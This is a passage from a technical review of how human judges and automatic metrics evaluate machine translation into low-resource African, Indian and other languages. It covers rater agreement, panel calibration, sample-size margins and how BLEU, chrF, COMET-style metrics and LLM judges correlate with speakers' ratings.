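where B measures how much the judges' average score varies from one translation to another, and E measures the disagreement left after allowing for one judge being generally stricter. If the judges differ only in strictness, E is 0 and the ICC is 1. English–Twi had an ICC of 0.86, so about 86% of the variation in the average scores reflects differences between translations that both judges noticed. For Zulu the figure was 0.39, and for Igbo 0.36.

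These figures describe the average of two judges, but outside the shared 300 translations only one judge rated each item. A standard formula converts the reliability of a two-judge average, R₂, into that of a single judge:

R₁ = R₂ / (2 − R₂).

| Language | Spearman's ρ between judges | ICC, average of two judges | Implied reliability of one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Kikuyu | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
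| Luo | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Amharic | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Hausa | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Lingala | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Zulu | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Igbo | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

By this estimate, less than a quarter of the variation in a single judge's Igbo or Zulu scores comes from differences that the second judge would also see.

Both pairs had passed the screening test, but two judges can pass it and still disagree completely about which translations are better. If most translations are good, the judges can score nearly all of them between 80 and 100 and always be within 20 points of each other. This may have happened with Zulu, where the systems scored relatively well. Kikuyu translations were much worse on average, and glaring errors are easy to agree on. A low ICC can therefore mean that the judges are unreliable or that the translations are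 too alike to rank, and the agreement table alone isn't enough to tell which.

Li and colleagues suspected that where two judges agreed poorly, one was better than the other. To find out which, they trained an automatic metric on the eight language pairs with the best agreement and compared its scores with each judge's. For Igbo, the metric's scores correlated at 0.39 with one judge's and 0.28 with the other's. For Zulu, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.27. They kept only the ratings of the judge who correlated more strongly with the metric.

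This is a weak way to choose between two speakers. The gap for Zulu is small, and the metric had not been trained on ratings for either language. A judge who spotted errors that the metric missed would have seemed less reliable. The team used the remaining Igbo and Zulu ratings only to train its new metric, SSA-COMET, and left both languages out of the test set.

Another filter, applied to the whole dataset, removed translations that a judge had rated in the top fifth but that were in the bottom fifth for chrF, meaning they shared few characters with the reference. It also removed the opposite cases. Some of these ratings must have been careless. But a good translation in a different dialect from the reference would also get a high rating and a low chrF score, and native speakers are best placed to recognise one.

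Each judge earned about $590 for 3,300 ratings, or 18 cents per rating. That is $10.70 an hour if each rating takes one minute, and $5.40 if it takes two. Two judges for one language cost about $1,200, and reference translations of the 1,500 source sentences cost another $700. A ministry or a software company can easily afford these amounts, but finding and screening the judges is probably harder.

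### Kokborok and Oshiwambo

Most communities have no project as large as these African ones. Kokborok has about 1.5 million speakers and is an official language of Tripura, in north-east India. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok*, Nyalang and Debbarma (2026) had three volunteers rate 50 translations from English on five-point scales. One was a linguistic expert, one a native speaker who researches Kokborok linguistics, and one a native speaker with no training.

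They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of items that two judges score identically, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two judges match on 75% of items and chance would give 25%, κ is 0.67. The expert and the researcher had a κ of 0.67 for adequacy. The untrained speaker's κ was 0.13 with the expert and 0.004 with the researcher, so the speaker and the researcher matched about as often as chance would predict.

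The untrained speaker liked and disliked different translations from the expert and the researcher, but their average adequacy scores were similar: 3.64 for the untrained speaker, 3.76 for the expert and 3.84 for the researcher. Anyone who saw only the averages would have concluded that the three agreed.

Nyalang and Debbarma attribute the difference in scores to untrained raters interpreting the scale differently. That's plausible, but the two specialists may also share a formal standard that ordinary speakers don't follow, and Kokborok has nine dialects. One untrained speaker and 50 sentences are too few to show which explanation is right. A practice round followed by a discussion, as in AfriMTE, could help, because the speaker would have to explain the scores that looked wrong to the specialists.

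The same project also shows how useful it is to have team members who can read the language. The researchers had used Gemini to produce 24,999 Kokborok translations as training data and planned to filter out bad ones with LaBSE, a model that estimates whether sentences in two languages have the same meaning. A cut-off of 0.3 would have discarded 55% of the translations. When the researchers read a selection, they found acceptable translations even among those that scored below 0.1. LaBSE had not been trained on Kokborok, so its scores were close to useless. The check was informal, but a team that couldn't read Kokborok would have had no reason to doubt the filter.

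Küpers (2026) has published a plan for testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, the two written standards of Oshiwambo, which about half of Namibian households speak at home. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* will have 600 English items with human translations. In early 2027, between five and ten speakers of each dialect will rate a sample of 50 for adequacy and fluency.

These raters will come from about 40 volunteers who already help Ongiini AI, the project that runs the benchmark and a WhatsApp assistant. Küpers acknowledges a real selection bias, since people who volunteer for a project tend to support it. To limit this bias, the organisers will hide which system produced each translation and show the translations in random order. Each session will include 5 to 10 items already known to be good or bad, and the organisers can exclude anyone who misjudges them. They will also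 publish the group's ages, regions and professions and, if possible, recruit outside linguists from Namibian universities or Masakhane.

Hiding the systems' names should stop volunteers from favouring one system over another. It won't stop supporters of the project from scoring every translation generously, which would raise all the scores without changing the ranking. The known bad items could reveal this generosity if some contain subtle errors. Küpers also plans to calculate agreement among the volunteers alone and again with the outside linguists included, which should show whether the volunteers judge differently from the linguists.

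### What speakers bring and what they are asked to give

Community members know what people will use a translation for. About 30% of the Oshiwambo items are paraphrases of questions that users sent to the WhatsApp assistant, with personal details removed. Other items test Namibian place names, amounts in Namibian dollars, and the respectful titles *Tate*, *Meme* and *Kuku*. A translation that addresses an elder as if they were a child may preserve every fact and still be unusable, and an outsider would be unlikely to test for this.

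Supporters of community evaluation also want speakers to have some ownership of the data. In Masakhane, Nigerian members translated their own religious stories and university theses into Yoruba and Igbo so that models would learn from texts that represent their culture. Contributors submitted benchmarks under their own names, and the 2020 study lists dozens of authors, beginning with the symbol ∀, which stands for the whole community. Küpers will name the Oshiwambo translators and publish their work under a licence that requires credit, to guard against companies using it without attribution. The licence also lets any company use the data without paying, so speakers have little control over it.

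Not everyone who does this work is paid. The Oshiwambo translators receive professional rates, while the raters are volunteers who receive an acknowledgement. Masakhane's 2020 evaluators were also volunteers, so Nekoto and colleagues set no minimum number of sentences. As a result, Luo had 30 corrected TED sentences and Hausa had 120. Unpaid work also tends to favour people with free time.

Catalan, a researcher at Samsung Research Philippines, proposes a website for recruiting evaluators, who would choose what they receive in return, such as money, an acknowledgement or authorship of the resulting paper. They would rate translations with sliders and earn badges, which would be more valuable for languages with few evaluators. The site would block copying and pasting and use an AI-text detector to deter evaluators from having a chatbot write their corrections. Nobody has tested the design.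 Catalan would judge its success by the number of users, the time they spend on the site and the tasks they complete, but none of these measures the quality of the ratings.

A small community can also struggle to separate building models from evaluating them. In Masakhane's evaluation, some of the people checking translations were technologists from the same group that had built the models. Nekoto and colleagues count this as a strength, because the people who find the errors can fix them. The overlap is less reassuring to a buyer who wants an independent opinion, especially when one person has corrected the whole sample. Paid projects have conflicts of interest too. A Google grant supported SSA-MTE, three of its authors work at Google, and the systems rated include Google Translate and Gemini. Neither arrangement proves that the results are biased, but outside judges could check a sample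 at little cost.

Dialect is harder, because recruiting more judges may increase disagreement. AfriMTE dropped translations on which scores differed widely, and SSA-MTE dropped one of the two Igbo judges. Both choices make the data more consistent but may hide cases where a translation works in one district and not in another. Küpers will have both translators work independently on 30 of the items and will publish the two versions side by side, without declaring either correct.

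The plan leaves less room for disagreement in the ratings. An outside academic will review any item on which raters differ by two points or more. With up to ten raters using a five-point scale, that could easily be most of the 50 items, and the academic may speak a different variety of the language from the volunteers. Publishing the ratings by region would let a clinic in Ohangwena see whether people there understood the text.

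## Hired judges, their qualifications and the statistics of small samples

Large developers usually hire judges through translation agencies, which find and pay them. For Meta's studies in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), Licht, Gao and colleagues accepted only professional translators who had at least three years' experience, spoke the language natively and had good English.

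Paying professionals makes it easier to find judges for Amharic or Zulu, but every language still has its own panel, and some panels are stricter than others. This makes it hard for a developer to tell which of 200 languages are ready for release.

### A scale for meaning

Licht and colleagues designed a five-point scale called XSTS (cross-lingual semantic textual similarity). A judge sees two sentences in different languages, without being told which is the source, and rates how similar they are in meaning.

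| Score | Relation between the sentences | Example from the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different topics, or less than half of the main ideas in common | A woman plays the violin; a young lady enjoys listening to the guitar |
| 2 | Some details in common, but something important differs or is missing | Birds fly out of the nest; birds fly into it |
| 3 | Mostly equivalent, with differences in unimportant details | Sailors set out on a rainy Tuesday; sailors set out on a Tuesday |
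| 4 | Paraphrases that differ in formality, style or emphasis | A plain advertisement; a more urgent one |
| 5 | Equivalent in both meaning and usage | Two equally casual greetings |

XSTS does not score fluency, because many of the source texts were social media posts, which are often ungrammatical, and Licht and colleagues expected judges to disagree more about style than about meaning. The scale also allows small factual changes. In one example of a score of 3, two pounds of rice become one kilogram, which is about a tenth more. A change of that size hardly matters on a shopping list but could matter in a prescription.

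The team compared XSTS with a five-point version of direct assessment on 250 social media posts, in both directions between English and six other languages. Average agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several judges, was 0.55 for XSTS and 0.43 for direct assessment. However, XSTS did better in only 7 of the 12 directions, and its agreement varied widely. For Indonesian, it was 0.12 when translating into English and 0.99 in the other direction. Because of this variation, the average is a poor guide to the agreement a new panel would achieve.

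### One set of sentences for every panel

Clearer definitions don't make every panel equally strict. To correct for this, Licht and colleagues gave all the judges the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each consisting of a machine translation and a human reference. Earlier judges had agreed on the scores for these pairs. The adjustment for a language is

α = agreed average − panel's average on the shared set,

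and the team adds α to all of that panel's scores. If the agreed average is 3.0 and a panel gives 3.2, the panel is too lenient, so its scores for real translations fall by 0.2.

The study covered 14 languages, and some of the adjustments were much larger than that.

| Translation into English from | Raw score | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | −0.30 | 4.64 |
| Slovenian | 4.88 | −0.41 | 4.47 |
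| Portuguese | 4.61 | +0.04 | 4.65 |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 | +0.49 | 4.19 |

Slovenian originally led Bulgarian by 1.18 points, which looks like the difference between an excellent system and a mediocre one. The adjustment reduced the lead to 0.28, so most of the gap came from the judges.

Nobody knows the true scores, so Licht and colleagues checked whether the adjusted scores agreed better with BLEU. The correlation across both directions rose from 0.80 to 0.85. The new ranking also came closer to what they expected from the amount of training text and each language's similarity to English. Both checks are indirect, and the second relies on the researchers' intuition.

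The method also assumes that people are equally strict when comparing two English sentences and when comparing English with their own language. A translator who is lenient about English but strict about Zulu would get the wrong adjustment. And adding a constant can't make an erratic judge's scores consistent.

Meta used XSTS and a shared calibration set for *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the project that produced NLLB-200. In *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which describes a Meta system for speech and text, three judges from a pool of up to 30 per language pair rated each item, and the calibration items were mixed in with the real ones.

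### Rating 161 directions

For the 1,600-language system, Alastruey and colleagues extended XSTS so that judges also lower the score if a translation uses the wrong level of formality, or if a sentence is acceptable alone but confusing in its paragraph. A sentence's score is the median of three ratings. A paragraph's score is the harmonic mean of its sentence scores, which gives more weight to bad sentences. A paragraph with sentence scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an ordinary average of 4.0 but a harmonic mean of 2.5.

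In a comparison over 14 translation directions, judges agreed much better with the new protocol (0.80 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with the original XSTS (0.57) or a simplified MQM (0.44). Part of the improvement may come from the team's practice of sending back deliveries in which raters differed by two points or more on much more than 3% of the items. Vendors who know this have a reason to make their raters agree, so the team also checked whether any two raters matched so often that one might have copied the other.

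### Bhojpuri and Maasai at WMT

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the best-known annual contests between translation systems. In 2025, it evaluated translations from English into Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, and into the Kenyan variety of Maasai. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how professional translators marked the errors in each passage as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. This protocol, called ESA, is a simpler relative of MQM. Every judge also completed the same control task, which let the organisers compare the judges.

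| From English into | Judges | Seconds per passage | Correlation between judges | Lowest and highest average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 40 | 0.96 | 0.9 – 78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 97 | 0.85 | 1.7 – 94.9 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 62 | 0.69 | 10.5 – 87.5 |
| Russian | 6 | 68 | 0.36 | 56.2 – 83.4 |
| Chinese | 39 | 96 | 0.23 | 70.5 – 88.4 |
| Maasai | 4 | 57 | 0.17 | 0.5 – 9.8 |

As in the African ratings, judges agreed most when bad translations were easy to spot. The three Egyptian Arabic judges, who rated systems ranging from useless to good, worked fastest and agreed most, while the Chinese judges had to tell good translations from slightly better ones.

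The Maasai scores are harder to explain. The professional human translation scored 9.6 out of 100, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro at 9.8. Perhaps the translator did poor work, or the judges spoke a different variety from the translator, or they misunderstood the scale. Four judges whose scores correlate at 0.17 are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The official ranking still puts Gemini alone in first place because its lead passed a significance test. Such a test can show that a lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of passages, but it can't show whether the judges were measuring the right thing.

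WMT (2026) added Ladin and Ligurian, two minority languages of Italy, and Northern Sámi. Its sponsors included the Ladin cultural institute and the Council for Ligurian Linguistic Heritage. It planned to have judges compare systems' translations directly, an approach that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. In the parallel contest for automatic metrics, WMT (2026) warned entrants that some languages would probably have no reference translations. Any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected, so they would no longer be independent human translations.

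### What qualified judges find when they have time

WMT has not always used professionals. According to *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025), Markus Freitag and colleagues argued in 2021 that it should, because of low correlations in the data from crowd workers. They recommended that professionals either mark errors with MQM or use a simpler rating scale.

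Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, found that WMT's later judges were still missing most errors. They took English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest, seven by leading systems and one by a human, and had two new groups judge them. The first group, native Russian speakers with advanced English, used almost the same ESA protocol as WMT. The second group was 13 professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview. They used a new protocol, RATE, with fewer error categories than MQM, five severity levels, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

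| | WMT's judges | In-house evaluators | Expert translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | ESA | ESA with extra examples | RATE |
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Groups of translations the scores could separate | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The middle column is the most informative. The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as WMT's judges under nearly the same protocol, so most of the difference must come from the people and the time they took. Popov and colleagues could not afford to have the same people use every protocol, so it is impossible to separate the effects of skill, time and the extra examples in the instructions.

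The overlap suggests that many of the additional errors were real, although more marks don't necessarily mean more accurate marks. The experts found 90% of the errors that WMT's judges had marked, while WMT's judges found only 21% of the errors that the experts had marked. The experts missed about a third of the errors that the in-house group marked. Either the in-house group was too strict or six minutes wasn't enough to find everything.

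The extra care also changed the results. On the overall score, WMT's judges could not separate the human translation from six of the seven machine translations. The experts scored the best system higher than the human for accuracy (83.7 against 80.8) but lower for fluency (84.1 against 87.1). Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose system was among the seven, but the experts ranked that system fifth of the eight translations on overall score.

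The study covers a single language pair, with plenty of professional translators and systems close to human quality. Such systems make subtle errors that a hurried judge misses. In a language where systems still produce gibberish, half a minute may be enough to see that a translation is useless. The finding becomes more relevant as a system improves, since only a careful reader will notice the remaining errors.

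The method would be hard to copy in a language with few judges. The experts rated 3,976 translations, which would take about 418 hours at the median time per translation, or more than five full weeks for each of two judges. The team also paid the experts twice the in-house group's hourly rate. Most projects for small languages will have to work with far fewer ratings.

### How precise is an average of 50 ratings?

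Suppose an evaluator chooses *n* translations at random and the ratings have a standard deviation of *s*, meaning that they typically differ from their average by about *s*. The standard error of the average is

SE = s / √n.

In about 95% of samples, the average rating falls within 1.96 standard errors of the average that rating every translation would give. With 50 ratings and a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error is 1/√50 ≈ 0.14, so the margin of error is about ±0.28 points.

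| Ratings | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | ±0.28 |
| 110 | 0.10 | ±0.19 |
| 250 | 0.06 | ±0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | ±0.06 |

The 50 Kokborok translations that Nyalang and Debbarma evaluated had an average adequacy of 3.74 out of 5. If the standard deviation was about 1, the system's true average could be anywhere from 3.46 to 4.02. A new version that scored 3.9 on another 50 sentences might be no better. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many ratings.

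*Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) compared eight models for Bhili, a language of western India, using two bilingual experts per translation direction to rate 250 segments. The experts first rated 50 of the same segments and discussed their disagreements. Their final agreement was between 0.53 and 0.66.

For *Back-Translation Still Matters* (2026), three scholars per language ranked three translations of each of 110 sentences in Odia and Sanskrit. Ranking prevents differences in strictness between judges from affecting the results, because every judge has to use first, second and third place equally often. However, the top-ranked system may still be unfit to use. If a judge had no real preference, each system's average rank from that judge would usually be within about 0.15 of 2.

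When comparing two systems, an evaluator should have judges rate both on the same sentences. The standard error of the difference is

s √(2(1 − r) / n),

where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' ratings from sentence to sentence. With 50 different sentences for each system, *r* is 0 and the margin is ±0.39. If both translate the same 50 sentences and *r* is 0.6, it falls to ±0.25, because a hard sentence lowers both scores.

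These margins only cover luck in the choice of sentences. They don't allow for the possibility that another panel would have been stricter. The 14 adjustments for translation into English in Licht and colleagues' study have a standard deviation of 0.23, so the standard error for an uncalibrated panel is roughly

√(0.23² + s²/n).

With *s* equal to 1 and 50 ratings, the margin grows from ±0.28 to ±0.53. Rating 1,000 translations reduces it only to ±0.46, because the same panel still does the rating. A developer comparing languages with an uncalibrated panel should therefore pay for calibration before buying more ratings. If one panel rates two systems in the same language, its strictness affects both scores and largely cancels out.

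Calibration needs enough items too. Suppose a panel's ratings differ from the agreed ones with a standard deviation of 0.7. Then 1,000 pairs measure the panel's strictness to within 0.04, but 20 pairs measure it only to within 0.31. Alastruey and colleagues included 20 calibration items in each delivery to check whether raters had understood the guidelines. Twenty items are enough for that check but too few for adjusting scores by a few tenths.

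### Unreliable judges make metrics look worse

Researchers also use human ratings to test automatic metrics, and errors in the ratings lower the correlation between the two. Let T be the average score that a translation would get from a very large number of judges. One judge's rating is Y = T + E, where E is that judge's error. The judge's reliability, R, is the share of the variance in Y that comes from T.

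If the judge's errors are unrelated to the metric's score M, they add nothing to the covariance between M and Y, so cov(M, Y) = cov(M, T). They do increase the spread of the ratings, from sd(T) to sd(T)/√R. Dividing the covariance by the larger spread gives

corr(M, Y) = corr(M, T) × √R.

The agreement figures from Li and colleagues imply a reliability of about 0.76 for a single Twi judge and 0.22 for a single Igbo judge. A metric with a true correlation of 0.70 in both languages would then show an observed correlation of 0.70 × √0.76 ≈ 0.61 for Twi and 0.70 × √0.22 ≈ 0.33 for Igbo. A reader would conclude that the metric works for Twi and fails for Igbo, although it is equally good in both. Even a perfect metric could reach a correlation of only about 0.47 with the Igbo ratings.

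Averaging several judges helps, because their individual errors partly cancel out. The reliability of an average of *k* judges is

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

By this formula, it would take about 11 judges as unreliable as the Igbo pair to match one Twi judge. The project had two.

Researchers can also use the first formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by √R to estimate the true one. This is risky when R is small, because a slight error in R changes the estimate a lot. The method also fails if the judge and the metric make the same mistakes. For example, if a hurried judge and the metric both give high scores to sentences just for being fluent, the observed correlation will be too high.

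### Stretching a few ratings with a metric

A metric can score thousands of translations at almost no cost, so it is natural to combine its scores with a small number of human ratings. Suppose judges rate *n* translations from a much larger set, and the metric scores them all. The combined estimate of the human average is

average rating − b × (metric's average on the rated translations − metric's average on all translations).

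The second part corrects for an unlucky sample. Suppose judges rate 100 translations at an average of 60. The average metric score is 0.70 for these translations but 0.66 for the whole set, so the judges seem to have received better translations than usual. If a rise of 0.01 in the metric usually goes with a rise of half a point in the rating, *b* is 50 and the corrected average is 60 − 50 × 0.04 = 58.

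If the whole set is so large that chance hardly affects the metric's average on it, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2b cov(M, Y) + b² σ_M²) / n,

where σ_Y and σ_M are the standard deviations of the ratings and the metric's scores. This is smallest when b = cov(M, Y) / σ_M². Substituting that value gives

σ_Y² (1 − ρ²) / n,

where ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the metric and the ratings. The variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ², so *n* ratings do the work of n / (1 − ρ²).

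| Correlation between metric and ratings | What 100 ratings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 110 |
| 0.47 | 128 |
| 0.62 | 162 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

The best metric that Alastruey and colleagues tested had an average rank correlation of 0.62 for translation between high-resource languages, and 0.47 for translation from those languages into languages with less text. An earlier metric had a correlation of about 0.30 with the less consistent of Li and colleagues' two Igbo judges. That project paid 18 cents per rating, so the ten additional ratings are worth $1.80.

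The saving is therefore smallest where judges are scarcest. Metrics tend to be weaker in those languages, and unreliable judges further lower the observed correlation, which the formula uses. But a bad metric does little harm, because the evaluator estimates *b* from the rated translations. If the metric is useless, *b* will be close to zero and the result will be almost the same as the plain average. The method requires a random sample, and it does not correct for the judges' strictness.

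### Choosing what to rate

Evaluators can also get more from a small budget by choosing which translations to show the judges. WMT did this twice in 2025. For news, speech and social media, the organisers first used a model that predicts from the source text alone how hard it will be to translate, and kept the hardest documents. They then sent judges the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF, because rating nearly identical translations is expensive and reveals little about which system is best.

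Comparing characters requires no knowledge of the language, so the second method works for Maasai as well as for Czech. It's less useful when all the systems are bad, because nonsensical translations also differ from each other. The difficulty model was trained on past ratings of translations, which come mainly from languages with more judges. It can recognise a complicated English sentence but may miss simple ones that are hard to translate into Maasai.

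Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, decide which system to evaluate next while the judges are still working. Judges first rate every system on five items. The program then chooses each system with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank, so the leader comes up twice as often as the runner-up. If the order of 15 systems stayed the same, the leader would receive about 30% of the later ratings and the last system 2%, compared with about 7% each under an equal split.

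The team simulated this with 290,000 ratings from 37 WMT campaigns. It measured how closely the ranking from a partial budget matched the ranking from all the ratings, giving most weight to the top places. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.924 with an equal split and 0.951 with the new method. WMT adopted this kind of sampling for its 2026 evaluation.

Uneven sampling makes plain averages misleading if the evaluator starts with the hardest items. Suppose system A scores 40, 50, 80 and 90 on four items, while B has been rated on only the first two and scores 50 and 60. A's average is 65 and B's is 55, although B was 10 points better on both items they share. Zouhar and colleagues assume that each score is the sum of the system's quality, the item's difficulty and random noise. Their model predicts 90 and 100 for B's missing scores, which raises B's average to 75. The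 match with the full ranking rose to 0.962 with this correction and with the items ordered by difficulty per minute of judging time.

The savings are likely to be smaller for a low-resource language. If only two systems support it, there are few weak ones to skip. If the judges are as inconsistent as the Igbo pair, five ratings could easily place the best system near the bottom, and correcting that would take some time. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that judges may become stricter as they see more and more good translations.

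These methods are designed to find the best system. A health ministry may need to know how often that system makes a serious mistake, and testing on the hardest documents will overestimate that rate. The ministry would get a better estimate by having judges rate a random sample of its own leaflets.

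## How well automatic metrics agree with speakers

An agency could use automatic scores to check every leaflet it publishes if those scores agreed closely enough with the ratings of people who speak the language.

### How each metric produces a score

BLEU counts words. It works out what share of the output's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, the score is

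BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where BP lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1.

chrF counts characters instead. It ignores spaces and compares runs of one to six characters. Precision, P, is the average share of the output's runs that occur in the reference, and recall, R, is the average share of the reference's runs that occur in the output. The score is

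chrF = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives recall more weight. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of words.

The two metrics differ most in languages that build long words from suffixes, such as Quechua. *Wasi* means "house", *wasiykuman* means "to our house" and *wasiykumanta* means "from our house". Suppose the reference is *Kunan warmakuna wasiykuman hamunku*, "Now the children are coming to our house", and a system outputs *wasiykumanta* instead of *wasiykuman*.

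Three of the output's four words match the reference, and so does one of its three word pairs, but no three- or four-word sequence does. BLEU is therefore 0, unless the program replaces the zero counts with small numbers, as many do for single sentences. The score would have been the same if the system had written *mayuman*, "to the river".

For chrF, every run of characters in *wasiykuman* also occurs in *wasiykumanta*, so the word's recall is 1. The two extra letters reduce precision to an average of 0.78, because 10 of 12 single characters match, 9 of 11 pairs, and so on down to 5 of 7 six-character runs. The word alone scores 0.95 and the whole sentence 0.90.

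chrF can therefore separate a near miss from nonsense, which is useful when a system often gets the stem right and the ending wrong. But here the ending reverses the meaning, and 0.90 is far too generous. Both metrics can also punish a correct translation. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, point to Hausa, where *littafi* (book) becomes *littattafai* (books). An output with a different but equally valid plural loses the whole word in BLEU and part of it in chrF.

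COMET uses a neural network to compare meanings. An encoder, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, processes the source, the machine translation and the reference. A smaller network combines the results into a score. Developers train the metric on translations that people have rated, to reduce the squared difference between its scores and the human ratings. COMET22, a widely used version, uses the encoder XLM-R, which was trained on text in 100 languages. The ratings used to train COMET22 include no translations into African languages.

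Quality estimation (QE) works the same way but without a reference translation. This is harder because the encoder has to match meanings across two languages instead of comparing two texts in the same language. An agency with a new leaflet needs QE because the leaflet has no reference translation yet.

An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to score translations. Li and colleagues, who built SSA-COMET, gave each model the rating scale their human judges used and five rated translations, one from each fifth of the score range. The prompt also included the source, the translation to be scored and, in some tests, the reference. If a model returned something other than a score, the team recorded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

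### Ten language pairs in the SSA-COMET study

Li and colleagues compared these metrics' scores with their judges' ratings of 11,527 translated news sentences. The table gives Spearman correlations for single sentences. MetricX-24, a learned metric from Google, is built on a much larger model than COMET22 is.

| Metric | Average of ten language pairs | Average without a reference | Emakhuwa, with a reference |
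|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.37 | – | 0.18 |
| chrF++ | 0.49 | – | 0.41 |
| COMET22 | 0.34 | – | 0.20 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

COMET22 agrees with speakers less than metrics that count matching words or characters, probably because its encoder, XLM-R, was trained on only two of the ten languages, Amharic and Hausa. Those are also the only two in which COMET22 beat chrF++, clearly in Amharic (0.55 against 0.44) and barely in Hausa. In Kikuyu, COMET22 scored 0.26 and chrF++ 0.60. The encoder's output captures little of the meaning of text in a language it wasn't trained on, whereas counting matching characters requires no knowledge of the language.

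An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained COMET-style metrics with different encoders on the same ratings, none of which were for African translations, and tested the metrics on AfriMTE, their collection of African ratings. The average correlation rose from 0.34 with XLM-R to 0.41 with a version of XLM-R that had received further training on African languages. For Igbo, it rose from 0.41 to 0.59. Training the metric on several combinations of source, output and reference at once raised the average to 0.44, and this version became AfriCOMET.

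SSA-COMET adds about 50,000 ratings for African languages to that recipe and uses an encoder that covers 76 languages. The encoder doesn't cover Emakhuwa, where SSA-COMET's correlation is only 0.33, lower than that of chrF++, and falls to 0.24 without a reference. Li and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, but SSA-COMET was also trained on no Emakhuwa ratings, whereas Gemini's prompt contained five, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Either way, chrF++ is a better choice for Emakhuwa than the leading metric for African languages, and Gemini is better still, with a correlation of 0.48 even without a reference.

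LLM judges generally do worse without the five examples. When Li and colleagues removed them, the average correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47 for Claude 3.7 and from 0.51 to 0.33 for the largest Llama 4 model. An LLM judge therefore still benefits from a qualified human judge, though only a few minutes of that person's time are needed. Asking the models to list the errors before giving a score also lowered the correlations, with GPT-4o's falling from 0.51 to 0.34.

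SSA-COMET had an advantage over every other metric in the table because its training and test data came from the same judges, translation systems and news site. Li and colleagues also tested it on AfriMTE, which has different judges, Wikipedia sentences and only one translation system per language. The comparison below is with AfriCOMET 1.1, which has the same encoder and design but was trained without African ratings.

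| Language | AfriCOMET 1.1 on SSA-MTE | SSA-COMET on SSA-MTE | AfriCOMET 1.1 on AfriMTE | SSA-COMET on AfriMTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Kikuyu | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Luo | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Twi | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Yoruba | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| All pairs in the test | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On AfriMTE, the 50,000 ratings made no difference to the average rank correlation, although they raised the ordinary Pearson correlation from 0.54 to 0.59. The figure for Twi fell from 0.70 to 0.19, so the headline figure may not hold elsewhere. Part of the fall is probably because AfriMTE covers only one translation system. When a test set mixes good and terrible systems, a metric can get much of the order right just by giving the terrible ones low scores. A buyer checking one supplier's output is closer to the AfriMTE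 case.

*AfriScience-MT* (2026), a benchmark for translating science into African languages, uses SSA-COMET as its main metric. This is a reasonable choice among available metrics, but SSA-COMET's African-language ratings all come from news, so its 0.63 agreement with speakers may not hold for scientific text.

### The ratings that clashed with chrF

Before testing the metrics, Li and colleagues discarded the ratings that disagreed most with chrF, meaning those in the top fifth on one scale and the bottom fifth on the other. They also discarded scores below 80 that had no marked errors. They applied both filters before splitting the data, so the filters affected the training, development and test sets.

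The paper doesn't report how many ratings each rule removed, but its totals limit how many any one rule could have removed. The judges produced 6,600 ratings for each of the nine main language pairs, counting both ratings of the 300 shared translations. After filtering, between 5,796 (Ewe) and 6,390 (Wolof) remained. The filters together removed about 6% on average and 12% for Ewe.

Removing even a few such ratings can noticeably raise a correlation, because the judge and chrF disagree most on those translations. If the two sets of scores followed a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.40, about 2.7% of translations would fall into the two discarded groups, and removing them would raise the correlation to 0.46.

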